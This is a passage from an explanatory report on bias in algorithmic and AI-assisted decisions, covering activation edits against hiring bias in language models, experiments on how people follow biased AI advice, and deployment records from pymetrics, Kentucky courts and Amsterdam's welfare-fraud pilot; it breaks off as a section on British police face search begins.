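Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how a model represents race and gender. As it processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. The method adjusts those numbers while the model is running:

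1. The researchers give the model many artificial scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white applicants, and average the activations for each group.
2. They subtract one average from the other to find a direction in which the activations differ by race.
3. They find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real CV, they move its activations to that midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

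For example, if one group's average position is 1 and the other's is 3, every candidate's position is set to 2. In symbols, v becomes v − (v·u − b)u, where v is the list of activations, u is the direction and b is the midpoint.

This edit worked much better than instructions alone. In four models with downloadable weights, the remaining bias was usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using other material. On a broad exam of general knowledge, three of the models lost about 1 percentage point or less, but the smallest, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7.

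The edit requires access to a model's internal activations, so customers of most commercial models would need the developer to apply it. Whoever applies it must also know which trait to look for, and Karvonen and Marks tested it only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women. Wu and colleagues use a related technique, activation steering, to counter dialect bias.

### A bias that was in no dataset

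All these tests check for prejudices that a model may already have. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could develop new ones. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, had 16 models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people.

The player advises the mayor of an imaginary town whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each group applies for a job, and the player picks one and learns whether the hire succeeded. The aim is to make as many successful hires as possible. There are four types of job, with doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor as examples. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player isn't told this.

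The main measure is how concentrated each group is in particular types of job. A group spread evenly over all four types scores 0, one split evenly between two types scores 1, and one confined to a single type scores 2. The table shows average scores for random assignment, people and some of the models. Random assignment scores above 0 because each group has about ten hires, which rarely divide evenly among the four types.

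| Decision-maker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before each answer | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The most advanced models from each developer averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did better on BBQ tended to do worse here. The jobs each group got varied widely between games, so the models were probably not reacting to something in the invented names.

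The separation arises because the models explore too little. Suppose a Tufa doctor succeeds and a Weki doctor fails through bad luck. These results favor hiring another Tufa doctor. If the model keeps hiring Tufa doctors, it gathers more evidence of their success but none that most Weki doctors would also have succeeded. With four groups and four types of job, and a 90% chance that each hire succeeds, the chance that at least one of the 16 combinations would fail on its first try is about 81% (1 − 0.9^16).

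When everyone is equally able, choosing the same group repeatedly loses no points, so it may not be a mistake. Wu and colleagues also ran a version in which each group was best at one type of job. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 did not help.

Unlike a real job application, the game gives a model little information besides group membership. When the researchers repeated it as a task of placing refugees in cities and added each person's age and education, most models separated the groups less. Details less relevant to the task, such as hair colour, had a smaller effect. The game therefore shows how a new stereotype can form, but its scores don't measure how much separation an employer using a model would get in practice.

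Asking models to reason first or making their answers more random had little effect on bias in most of them. General appeals to fairness helped only sometimes. The most effective remedy was to award a bonus for variety. The first hire from a group for a type of job earned an extra point, the second earned half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. Almost all the models then scored below the level of random assignment, though Gemini remained biased. If groups differ in a relevant qualification, the bonus may lead to fewer successful hires.

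This bias is hard to classify because it has two causes. The model's tendency to repeat an early success and an objective that rewards only successful hires are design features, which suggests algorithm bias. But the stereotype appears only after the model has made decisions and learned from their results. It is better classified as interaction bias, like the feedback loop in policing. Friedman and Nissenbaum's term "emergent bias" also fits. Cleaning the training data would not prevent it, and a test before launch would miss it unless the test included many decisions in sequence. An employer could reduce it by changing the objective or by making sure the model keeps trying candidates from every group.

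### Tracing a difference to its cause

A matched-input test can show that a finished system responds differently to different names, but not whether the cause was the original training text, later training or an interaction between the training and the prompt. Karvonen and Marks changed the prompt, which reveals what triggers a bias but not how the model acquired it.

To find the stage at which a bias enters, researchers can repeat the same test on versions of a model saved during training. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) did this with Olmo, a family of models whose developer publishes such versions. Bias related to age increased during supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. This stage also improved the model's ability to choose applicants by their skills and experience more than any other stage did, so developers would do better to look for the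 examples that cause the bias than to skip the stage.

Finding the source of a bias matters more if many employers' models share it. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same model on the same CV, half of the applicants could be rejected by all ten. *Monocultural Biases* compared models from ten providers and found shared biases, with rates of systemic exclusion from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

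## Experiments with people who use AI advice

In a matched-input test, researchers examine a model by itself, but in a bank, court or personnel office, a person usually reads the model's output and then decides. That step can turn fair advice into unfair decisions. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 of every 100 reliable borrowers in each of two groups. If loan officers overrule half of these mistakes in group A but only a fifth in group B, the bank refuses 5 of every 100 reliable borrowers in group A and 8 in group B.

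Researchers call it selective adherence when people follow advice more readily for one group than for another. Automation bias is a different problem, in which people accept all the advice and pass on any bias it contains. People can also misread a score. A score of 8 out of 10 may mean that a defendant ranks above about 70% of a comparison group, but a judge could take it for an 80% chance of reoffending. People may also use a prediction for a purpose its developers never intended, which Suresh and Guttag call deployment bias.

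To separate these effects from the model's own faults, experimenters give people the same cases and randomly assign whether they get advice, or which kind of advice they get.

### Risk scores and selective adherence

For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a score like those American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used age, type of offence and criminal history to predict whether a defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. In June 2018, 554 paid online participants each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated this risk. The profiles included race and sex, which the score did not use. Only some participants, chosen at random, saw the score.

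Seeing the score made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the score alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people without the score averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786, and the score itself 0.807. The false positive rates were 17.7%, 14.8% and 10.1%, respectively.

To find out whether people used the score differently for Black and white defendants, Green and Chen calculated its influence:

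influence = (t − c)/(r − c),

where r is the score, c is the average estimate of people who did not see it, and t is the average estimate of people who did. If people put a defendant's risk at 30% without the score, the score is 50%, and people who see it say 42%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. When the score was lower than people's own estimates, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. A high score therefore persuaded people more when the defendant was Black.

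People also departed from the score differently depending on the defendant's race. Their estimates for Black defendants were above the score 30% of the time and below it 29% of the time, compared with 22% and 37% for white defendants.

Some of this may be due to double counting rather than prejudice. Participants tended to give estimates above the score for defendants with previous arrests and convictions, which the score had already taken into account. Black defendants had more of both on average, so counting these twice raised the estimates for them more. After Green and Chen controlled for such differences, race was not significantly linked to departures from the score, but it was still linked to how much high scores influenced participants.

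The effect was modest. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised those estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This shows that people can add a disparity when they use a score, which an audit of the score alone would not detect. But the score also improved accuracy for both races, closing nearly 60% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the score itself in each case, so the experiment is not evidence that Black defendants would be better off if judges had no score.

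Besides estimating risk, a judge has to weigh it against a defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that scores may make officials more attentive to risk at the expense of other values. The NeurIPS talk summary *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports that people who saw scores in Green and Chen's joint experiments became more averse to risk. This could widen a gap between groups even if everybody read the scores correctly. If a judge lowers the threshold for detention from a 50% risk to a 40% risk, the change mainly affects whichever group has more members between those two figures.

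### Biased recommendations in hiring

Green and Chen's score was well calibrated, whereas Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested biased advice in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as sales engineer, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The fifth was unqualified, which helped to hide the study's purpose and showed who was paying attention.

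Participants first chose candidates without advice, then with three kinds of simulated AI recommendations. Some recommendations were neutral. Others had a moderate bias that either matched the bias of three real language models or reversed it. When the bias was severe, the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs and only non-white candidates for badly paid jobs, or the opposite.

Anyone who picked three qualified candidates had to choose two of one race and one of another. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and how often people chose more white candidates than others.

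| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: people | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, as in real models | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate, reversed | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, stereotypical | 100% | 90.4% | 0% | 13.8% |
| Severe, reversed | 0% | 9.3% | 100% | 84.8% |

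When the AI's advice was neutral or moderately biased, people's choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. When it was severely biased, people resisted a little but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time.

Two features of the design made it easy to follow the advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could agree with the AI without accepting a weaker candidate. Each participant also saw each kind of advice only once. Even an attentive person could hardly tell from one list that an AI was favouring a race, whereas a recruiter who screens hundreds of applicants has more chance to notice. The result is strong evidence that reviewing candidates one list at a time won't reveal a bias, but weaker evidence that people would choose an unqualified candidate because an AI did.

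Distrusting the AI's advice did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called the advice poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Those who said the advice was unimportant hardly changed their choices when severe bias matched the usual stereotype, but changed them by 49.3% on average when it contradicted the stereotype. Perhaps they recognised the familiar prejudice and guarded only against that. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson says, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

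### How people absorb a system's bias

A recruiter who copies biased advice might go back to choosing fairly once the advice is gone. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether the bias also changes people's own judgement. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
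2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. It answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.
3. Fifty new people did the same task. They gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. When the classifier disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time.
4. Over 300 rounds, the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's also shifted. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time beforehand, and by the last block of rounds they did so 61% of the time.

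The classifier increased the bias in the second step because the human answers were unreliable. When a picture contains little information that helps predict the label, a model makes fewer errors by giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the classifier on random labels, 53% of them "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time, which is right 53% of the time, the highest accuracy possible with such labels. When the labels were correct except for a bias of 3 percentage points, the classifier's bias was also 3 points. An employer's ratings of past staff could have the same effect if they are erratic and slightly favour one group.

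People learned the bias partly because the classifier was more biased than a person and partly because they knew it was an AI. In a version with only people, a second group learned from the first group's answers and a third group saw the second's. The bias did not grow, and the third group's own answers did not shift significantly. When Glickman and Sharot swapped the descriptions, people who thought the classifier was another person still picked up some of its bias, but less than those who knew it was an AI. People who saw other people's answers but thought they came from an AI changed their own in 32% of disagreements.

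A separate experiment with moving dots shows that learning from AI can also help. People who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate in the estimates they made before seeing its answers. People who worked with a biased one became more biased without realising how much it had affected them. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

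These results don't concern unfairness between groups, since a bias towards seeing sadness harms no particular group. The closest evidence on such unfairness comes from an experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men, although only about 44% of American financial managers are men of any race. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of the generated pictures, and chose again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

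This is a shift of about 6 percentage points. The researchers measured it immediately afterwards and don't know how long it lasts. They also did not train a new classifier on the answers of people the first one had influenced, so their experiments cover only one turn of the loop, from people to AI and back to people. The urn model of policing shows mathematically how the effect of a loop could keep growing over many turns, but it is still unknown whether human judgement would keep shifting in that way.

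### Good answers lost in conversation

Advice can also fail because of miscommunication between people and the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

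When researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The comparison group, who worked without these models, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. People with a model were no better at choosing what to do than people without one.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. Even when the model mentioned the right condition, people often left it out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones. Small differences in wording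 could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The trial's main results compare kinds of help, not groups of people, so the trial is not direct evidence that chatbots disadvantage any group. Bean and colleagues give a breakdown by sex in a supplement, along with checks on factors such as education and fluency in English. The trial supports the more general point that a model's accuracy alone does not predict how well people will do when they use it.

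That could produce a disparity if some groups find it harder to describe their symptoms in a form the model can use. Suppose a model helps people reach the right answer 95% of the time when their description is complete and 40% of the time when it is incomplete. If 60% of one group and 40% of another give complete descriptions, 73% of the first group and 62% of the second will get the right answer. A test with complete written scenarios would show no difference. The drop in accuracy that Pan and colleagues found for questions in other varieties of English would be in addition to this.

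The trial took place in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Developers will not find out whether they are by having a second language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients did better than people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real participants.

### Paid volunteers and real professionals

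Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing a short task for a few dollars. Green and Chen's participants typically finished in 12 minutes and earned about $3.50, and the CV screeners got $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Their answers did not affect whether anyone was jailed or hired. Judges and recruiters have training, fuller information and a reputation to protect, and may have to justify their decisions. They may also be tired, short of time or, unlike the participants, worried about being blamed for ignoring a warning. The experiments can show that a mechanism exists, but its effect could be larger or smaller at work.

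Expertise does not seem to fully protect people from the influence of AI advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) measured separately how well people tell cases apart and how much evidence they need before saying yes, which accuracy figures usually combine. It found that people who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but recommendations changed the amount of evidence they required just as much as for novices. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who are sceptical of AI may fall back on its advice when its recommendations are inconsistent. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

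Other experiments have found that AI advice has much less influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which advice changed people's predictions in only 7% of cases. That figure is not directly comparable with the one-third in the faces experiment, which counts only disagreements, but it is a reason not to assume that people always defer. In real courts, some judges often override the scores they are given.

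### Remedies that experimenters have tried

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting a risk score. In March 2019 they randomly assigned 1,156 people to six versions of the pretrial task, with 40 defendants each. The table shows four of them. Accuracy is on the same scale as before, and the score alone reached 0.803. The third column is the score's influence on estimates for Black defendants minus its influence for white defendants, in cases where the score was higher than people's own estimates. The last column shows how much further above the score people's estimates were for Black defendants than for white ones.

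| What people saw | Accuracy | Difference in influence | Difference in departures, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0.750 | – | – |
| Profile and score | 0.774 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Profile first, then the score after they had made an estimate | 0.782 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| Profile and score, then what the defendant went on to do | 0.751 | 0.38 | 4.1 |

Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the score worked best. It made them slightly more accurate and cut the two racial disparities by 81.5% and 73.9%. The second figure is more reliable because Green and Chen measured departures the same way in every version. In this version, they measured the score's influence from each person's own first estimate, so the third column leaves out any bias already in that estimate. In the other versions, they measured it from the average estimate of people who never saw a score.

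However, people in Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment also answered before they saw the classifier's answer, and they still picked up its bias over time. Judging first may stop people from anchoring on a number in a given case, but it won't stop them from learning a system's bias. Green and Chen's score was fairly sound, so what people learned from it was useful, and their first estimates were more accurate than those of people who never saw a score.

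Telling participants what each defendant had gone on to do was meant to train them, but it cancelled nearly all the benefit of the score. Each defendant had either broken the terms of release or not, and right after seeing the first outcome, many participants began to predict risks of 0% or 100%. Training might work better if it showed how often predictions of, say, 30% come true, instead of the outcomes of single cases.

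Green and Chen also tried listing the facts that had raised or lowered each score, partly so that people wouldn't count them twice. This didn't make people significantly more accurate, and they still tended to rate Black defendants above the score and white defendants below it. Explaining a system's bias may be more useful than explaining its reasoning. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI, and with an AI plus a visual explanation of its bias, in varying order. The explanation made their decisions fairer, but providing one requires an audit to measure the bias first.

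Wilson and colleagues tested something closer to workplace bias training. Half of their participants took an implicit association test on race and status before screening CVs, and the other half took it afterwards. Choices that went against the stereotype were about 13% more common among those who took the test first. But none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was statistically significant, and for Asian candidates the change came from people choosing them less often for low-paid jobs. People's test scores did not predict their choices. Taking the test may simply have reminded people to think about race, so a shorter reminder might work as well.

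Another simple option is to warn people that the AI can make mistakes. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a study which reports that people pick up less of an AI's bias after such a warning. However, they might forget the warning after months of mostly good advice.

A more thorough remedy is to remove the recommendation from the interface. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared an interface that recommends an answer with one that helps people examine hypotheses. Without a recommendation, people kept a stable and cautious standard of evidence and were no worse at telling cases apart. However, they had to do more of the thinking themselves, which removes some of the time AI saves.

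Suresh and Guttag reasonably suggest showing users how uncertain a prediction is, but Green and Chen's experiments did not test this. A risk score of 40% already expresses uncertainty about what one defendant will do, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is based on thousands of similar people or only a few. That information would matter most for groups with few people in the data.

### Human review as a safeguard

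Many laws and company policies rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Darapaneni and colleagues cite the right to human intervention in European data protection law and the human oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act. In a survey Wilson mentions, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

There are good reasons to keep people involved. A loan officer may know that a missed payment was the bank's own error, which a model can't learn from a record marked only "missed". A person can also listen to an appeal, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. Despite their results, Wilson and colleagues do not want employers to remove people from hiring. However, Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the team behind the CV experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short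 because they do not deal with AI's effect on that human's judgement.

The experiments show human review failing in two opposite ways. The CV screeners relied on the AI too much. They treated the races about equally until they saw biased advice, and then passed nearly all of it on. The people who estimated defendants' risks had a fairly sound score but relied on it too little. They departed from it in ways that made their estimates less accurate and less equal, and the few who said they followed it completely were the most accurate.

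A reviewer would therefore need to know which situation they are in, and Green and Chen's participants could not tell. In the 2018 experiment, more confident participants did worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to its actual accuracy and fairness on the cases they saw. General advice to be careful assumes that people can make this judgment. Green and Chen criticize the Wisconsin Supreme Court for making the same assumption when it allowed judges to use COMPAS as long as they exercised discretion and a notice described its limitations.

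An organisation can instead look for the pattern in its own decisions. For each case, it could record the reviewer's first judgement, the system's advice and the final decision, then compare how people from different groups with similar qualifications or records fare at each stage. If reviewers' first judgements are even-handed but their final decisions favour the same groups as the advice, the organisation should first fix or withdraw the model. If the advice is even-handed but the final decisions are not, a better model won't help much, and the organisation has to change how its reviewers work.

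## Records of systems in real use

A deployment record is an organisation's log of its system's advice, its staff's decisions and what happened afterwards. It covers the real applicants and staff and the settings in use, which an experiment can only imitate. Such records also run for years, so they can show an effect that fades or a fault that appears only when new people arrive.

Outsiders seldom get records of systems in real use. Privacy law often stops organisations from sharing records about individuals, vendors restrict access to their models, and evidence of a disparity could be used to sue the company that releases it. Sometimes the organisation has no such evidence to share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and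 that France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Even regulators can be unaware of known problems. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained that it had only just learned of bias in the police's national face-search software, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

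### Four million job applications

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had unusually good access to data from the screening company pymetrics. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the findings.

Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by how they played the games. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. It did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look at these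 because positions drew about 2,400 applications on average.

The label in this design is whether someone resembles the current staff, a proxy for whether they would do the job well. The games show no names or colleges, and pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model. In a study the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training had constrained them to avoid adverse impact.

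The models' recommendations passed the four-fifths rule when all positions were pooled, but showed adverse impact in some individual positions. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. People apply for particular jobs, though, and the US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.74% of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions as often as the most-recommended group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

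An invented example with two jobs shows how a pool can hide such gaps.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths test, but the selection rates look equal when the jobs are combined. At Berkeley, combining the departments instead produced a gap against women that did not exist within them.

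Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the research team, uses a similar example of warehouse and finance jobs. In the real data, the pool more likely looked acceptable because many positions with small gaps diluted a smaller number with large ones. Opposite gaps were probably not the main reason, since only 0.5% of the positions tested showed adverse impact against white applicants.

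The bias probably entered during model development, since each model learned from a different set of employees, but the records aren't enough to confirm this. It went unnoticed during evaluation because the company's published analysis pooled all positions. The debiasing step could also have missed it if later applicants differed from the people pymetrics had tested its models on. Comparing selection rates for each position as applications came in would have exposed the bias. Official guidance for New York City's hiring audit law appears to permit the same kind of pooling.

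About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out positions where too few applicants did, so they expect that they have undercounted the harm. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the rates could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

The data also contains no measure of job performance, so it can't show whether the models chose good employees, or whether an equally useful model would have had less impact on Black applicants. It also doesn't show that the tools "increase racial bias", as stated in the Stanford HAI summary, because there is no record of whom these employers would have picked without them. The nearest comparison is a field experiment with invented CVs, in which about 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. That experiment measured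 callbacks from employers, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 10.6%.

### One vendor, many rejections

The pymetrics records also show how the same person fared with different employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, about 3% would have received none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with about one in 6,000 under the same rough assumption. In a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues found more people with no recommendation than chance would produce, for every number of applications.

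The system's design helps explain this. Applicants could play the games only once in 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for every application in that time. One poor performance could therefore count against someone in all of those applications. In addition, 42 models served more than one company, so some applicants who thought they were getting a second chance received the same score again.

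The researchers checked whether this pattern occurs in hiring generally by reanalysing the field experiment that used invented CVs to send 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of candidates rejected by every employer was close to the number expected if employers decided independently. The two datasets differ in jobs, countries and measures of success, but the contrast suggests that the shared vendor matters.

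Applying for more positions lowers the risk of getting no recommendation, but more slowly than it would if the decisions were independent. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for everything, the researchers also limited each person to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

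An employer can't see this problem in its own records, and an audit by race or sex may miss it because the people rejected by every model may not share a protected trait. A vendor could find it by counting how many of the people who applied several times in a year were never recommended. The records can't rule out that some of them were unsuited to every job they applied for.

### Kentucky judges and risk scores

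In Kentucky, the problem arose from how judges used a risk score. They had long been able to consult the score, which predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* describes a new law that, from June 2011, required judges to consider the score when first setting bail. The law also made release without a money payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, though judges could override the default by giving a reason.

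When the legal scholar Stevenson studied the law's results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, there was "virtually no evidence" on how risk assessment tools affect jailing, crime or racial disparities. The law changed decisions at first, mostly for defendants with low or moderate scores. But judges gradually returned to their old habits, and more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). Stevenson found that the tool had not changed racial disparities among people in jail awaiting trial.

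Later work compared Black and white defendants with the same score. Judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was Black, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. They seem to have taken "moderate" as reassuring when the defendant was white and as a warning when the defendant was Black. Green and Chen found a similar pattern in an experiment, where high scores influenced volunteers more if the defendant was Black, but the judges' decisions determined who went to jail.

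Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures from the institutions around them, rather than simply ignoring a tool they distrusted. Judges may also have aims that a score leaves out. In Virginia, where judges see risk scores at sentencing, they regularly showed leniency to young defendants with high scores because they consider young people less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examine both states, conclude that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

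The fault therefore lay in deployment. Checking whether the score predicts equally well for each group, the usual test, would not have revealed it, because the score itself could have been sound. A court would have to compare how often judges depart from the default for Black and white defendants at the same risk level. If, for example, they did so for 20 of 100 white defendants at moderate risk and 35 of 100 Black ones, the gap would be clear within months. Kentucky's judges already had to give reasons for departing, so much of this information should have existed. But according to The Intercept, nobody oversaw how they used the scores.

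### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to avoid bias in Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and treat vulnerable groups fairly. It consulted academics and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports.

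The city answered a records request from Lighthouse Reports with code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from releasing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, outsiders could examine a public system in detail without seeing any applicant's records.

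Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which was gender or ethnic background. The table shows how the original version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
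| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the measure in the second row as its standard, to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. That burden can be heavy, since investigators may demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

Developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases labelled as worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among the remaining cases. Before the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones. Afterwards, the two rates were almost the same, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, as did the gap in the share of flags that were wrong.

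From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The city shelved the project that November.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of investigations to the training data, which came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in ordinary work. A model trained on such suspicious cases would flag too many people at the same cut-off. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

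Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction. The weights may have suited the old cases but not the new applicants. The labels depended on caseworkers' judgement, as the city admitted, so a change in how they judged could also have shifted the results. Blum and Stangl showed that reweighting can fail when the records have more than one fault.

The problem thus began with data collection and labelling, and the city's bias tests missed it because they relied on earlier cases. Monitoring caught it within three months. A less harmful way to catch it would have been to run the reweighted model on new applications without acting on its flags, and have experts check them. The city had done this with the original model, using applications from April 2021 to March 2022.

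Lighthouse Reports says that reducing one kind of unfairness will always increase another when the true rates differ between groups. This claim is stronger than the theorems support, because a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

### Police face search and the match threshold

British police search for unknown suspects among about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month. The search software gives each photo a similarity score and can return only those above a match threshold.

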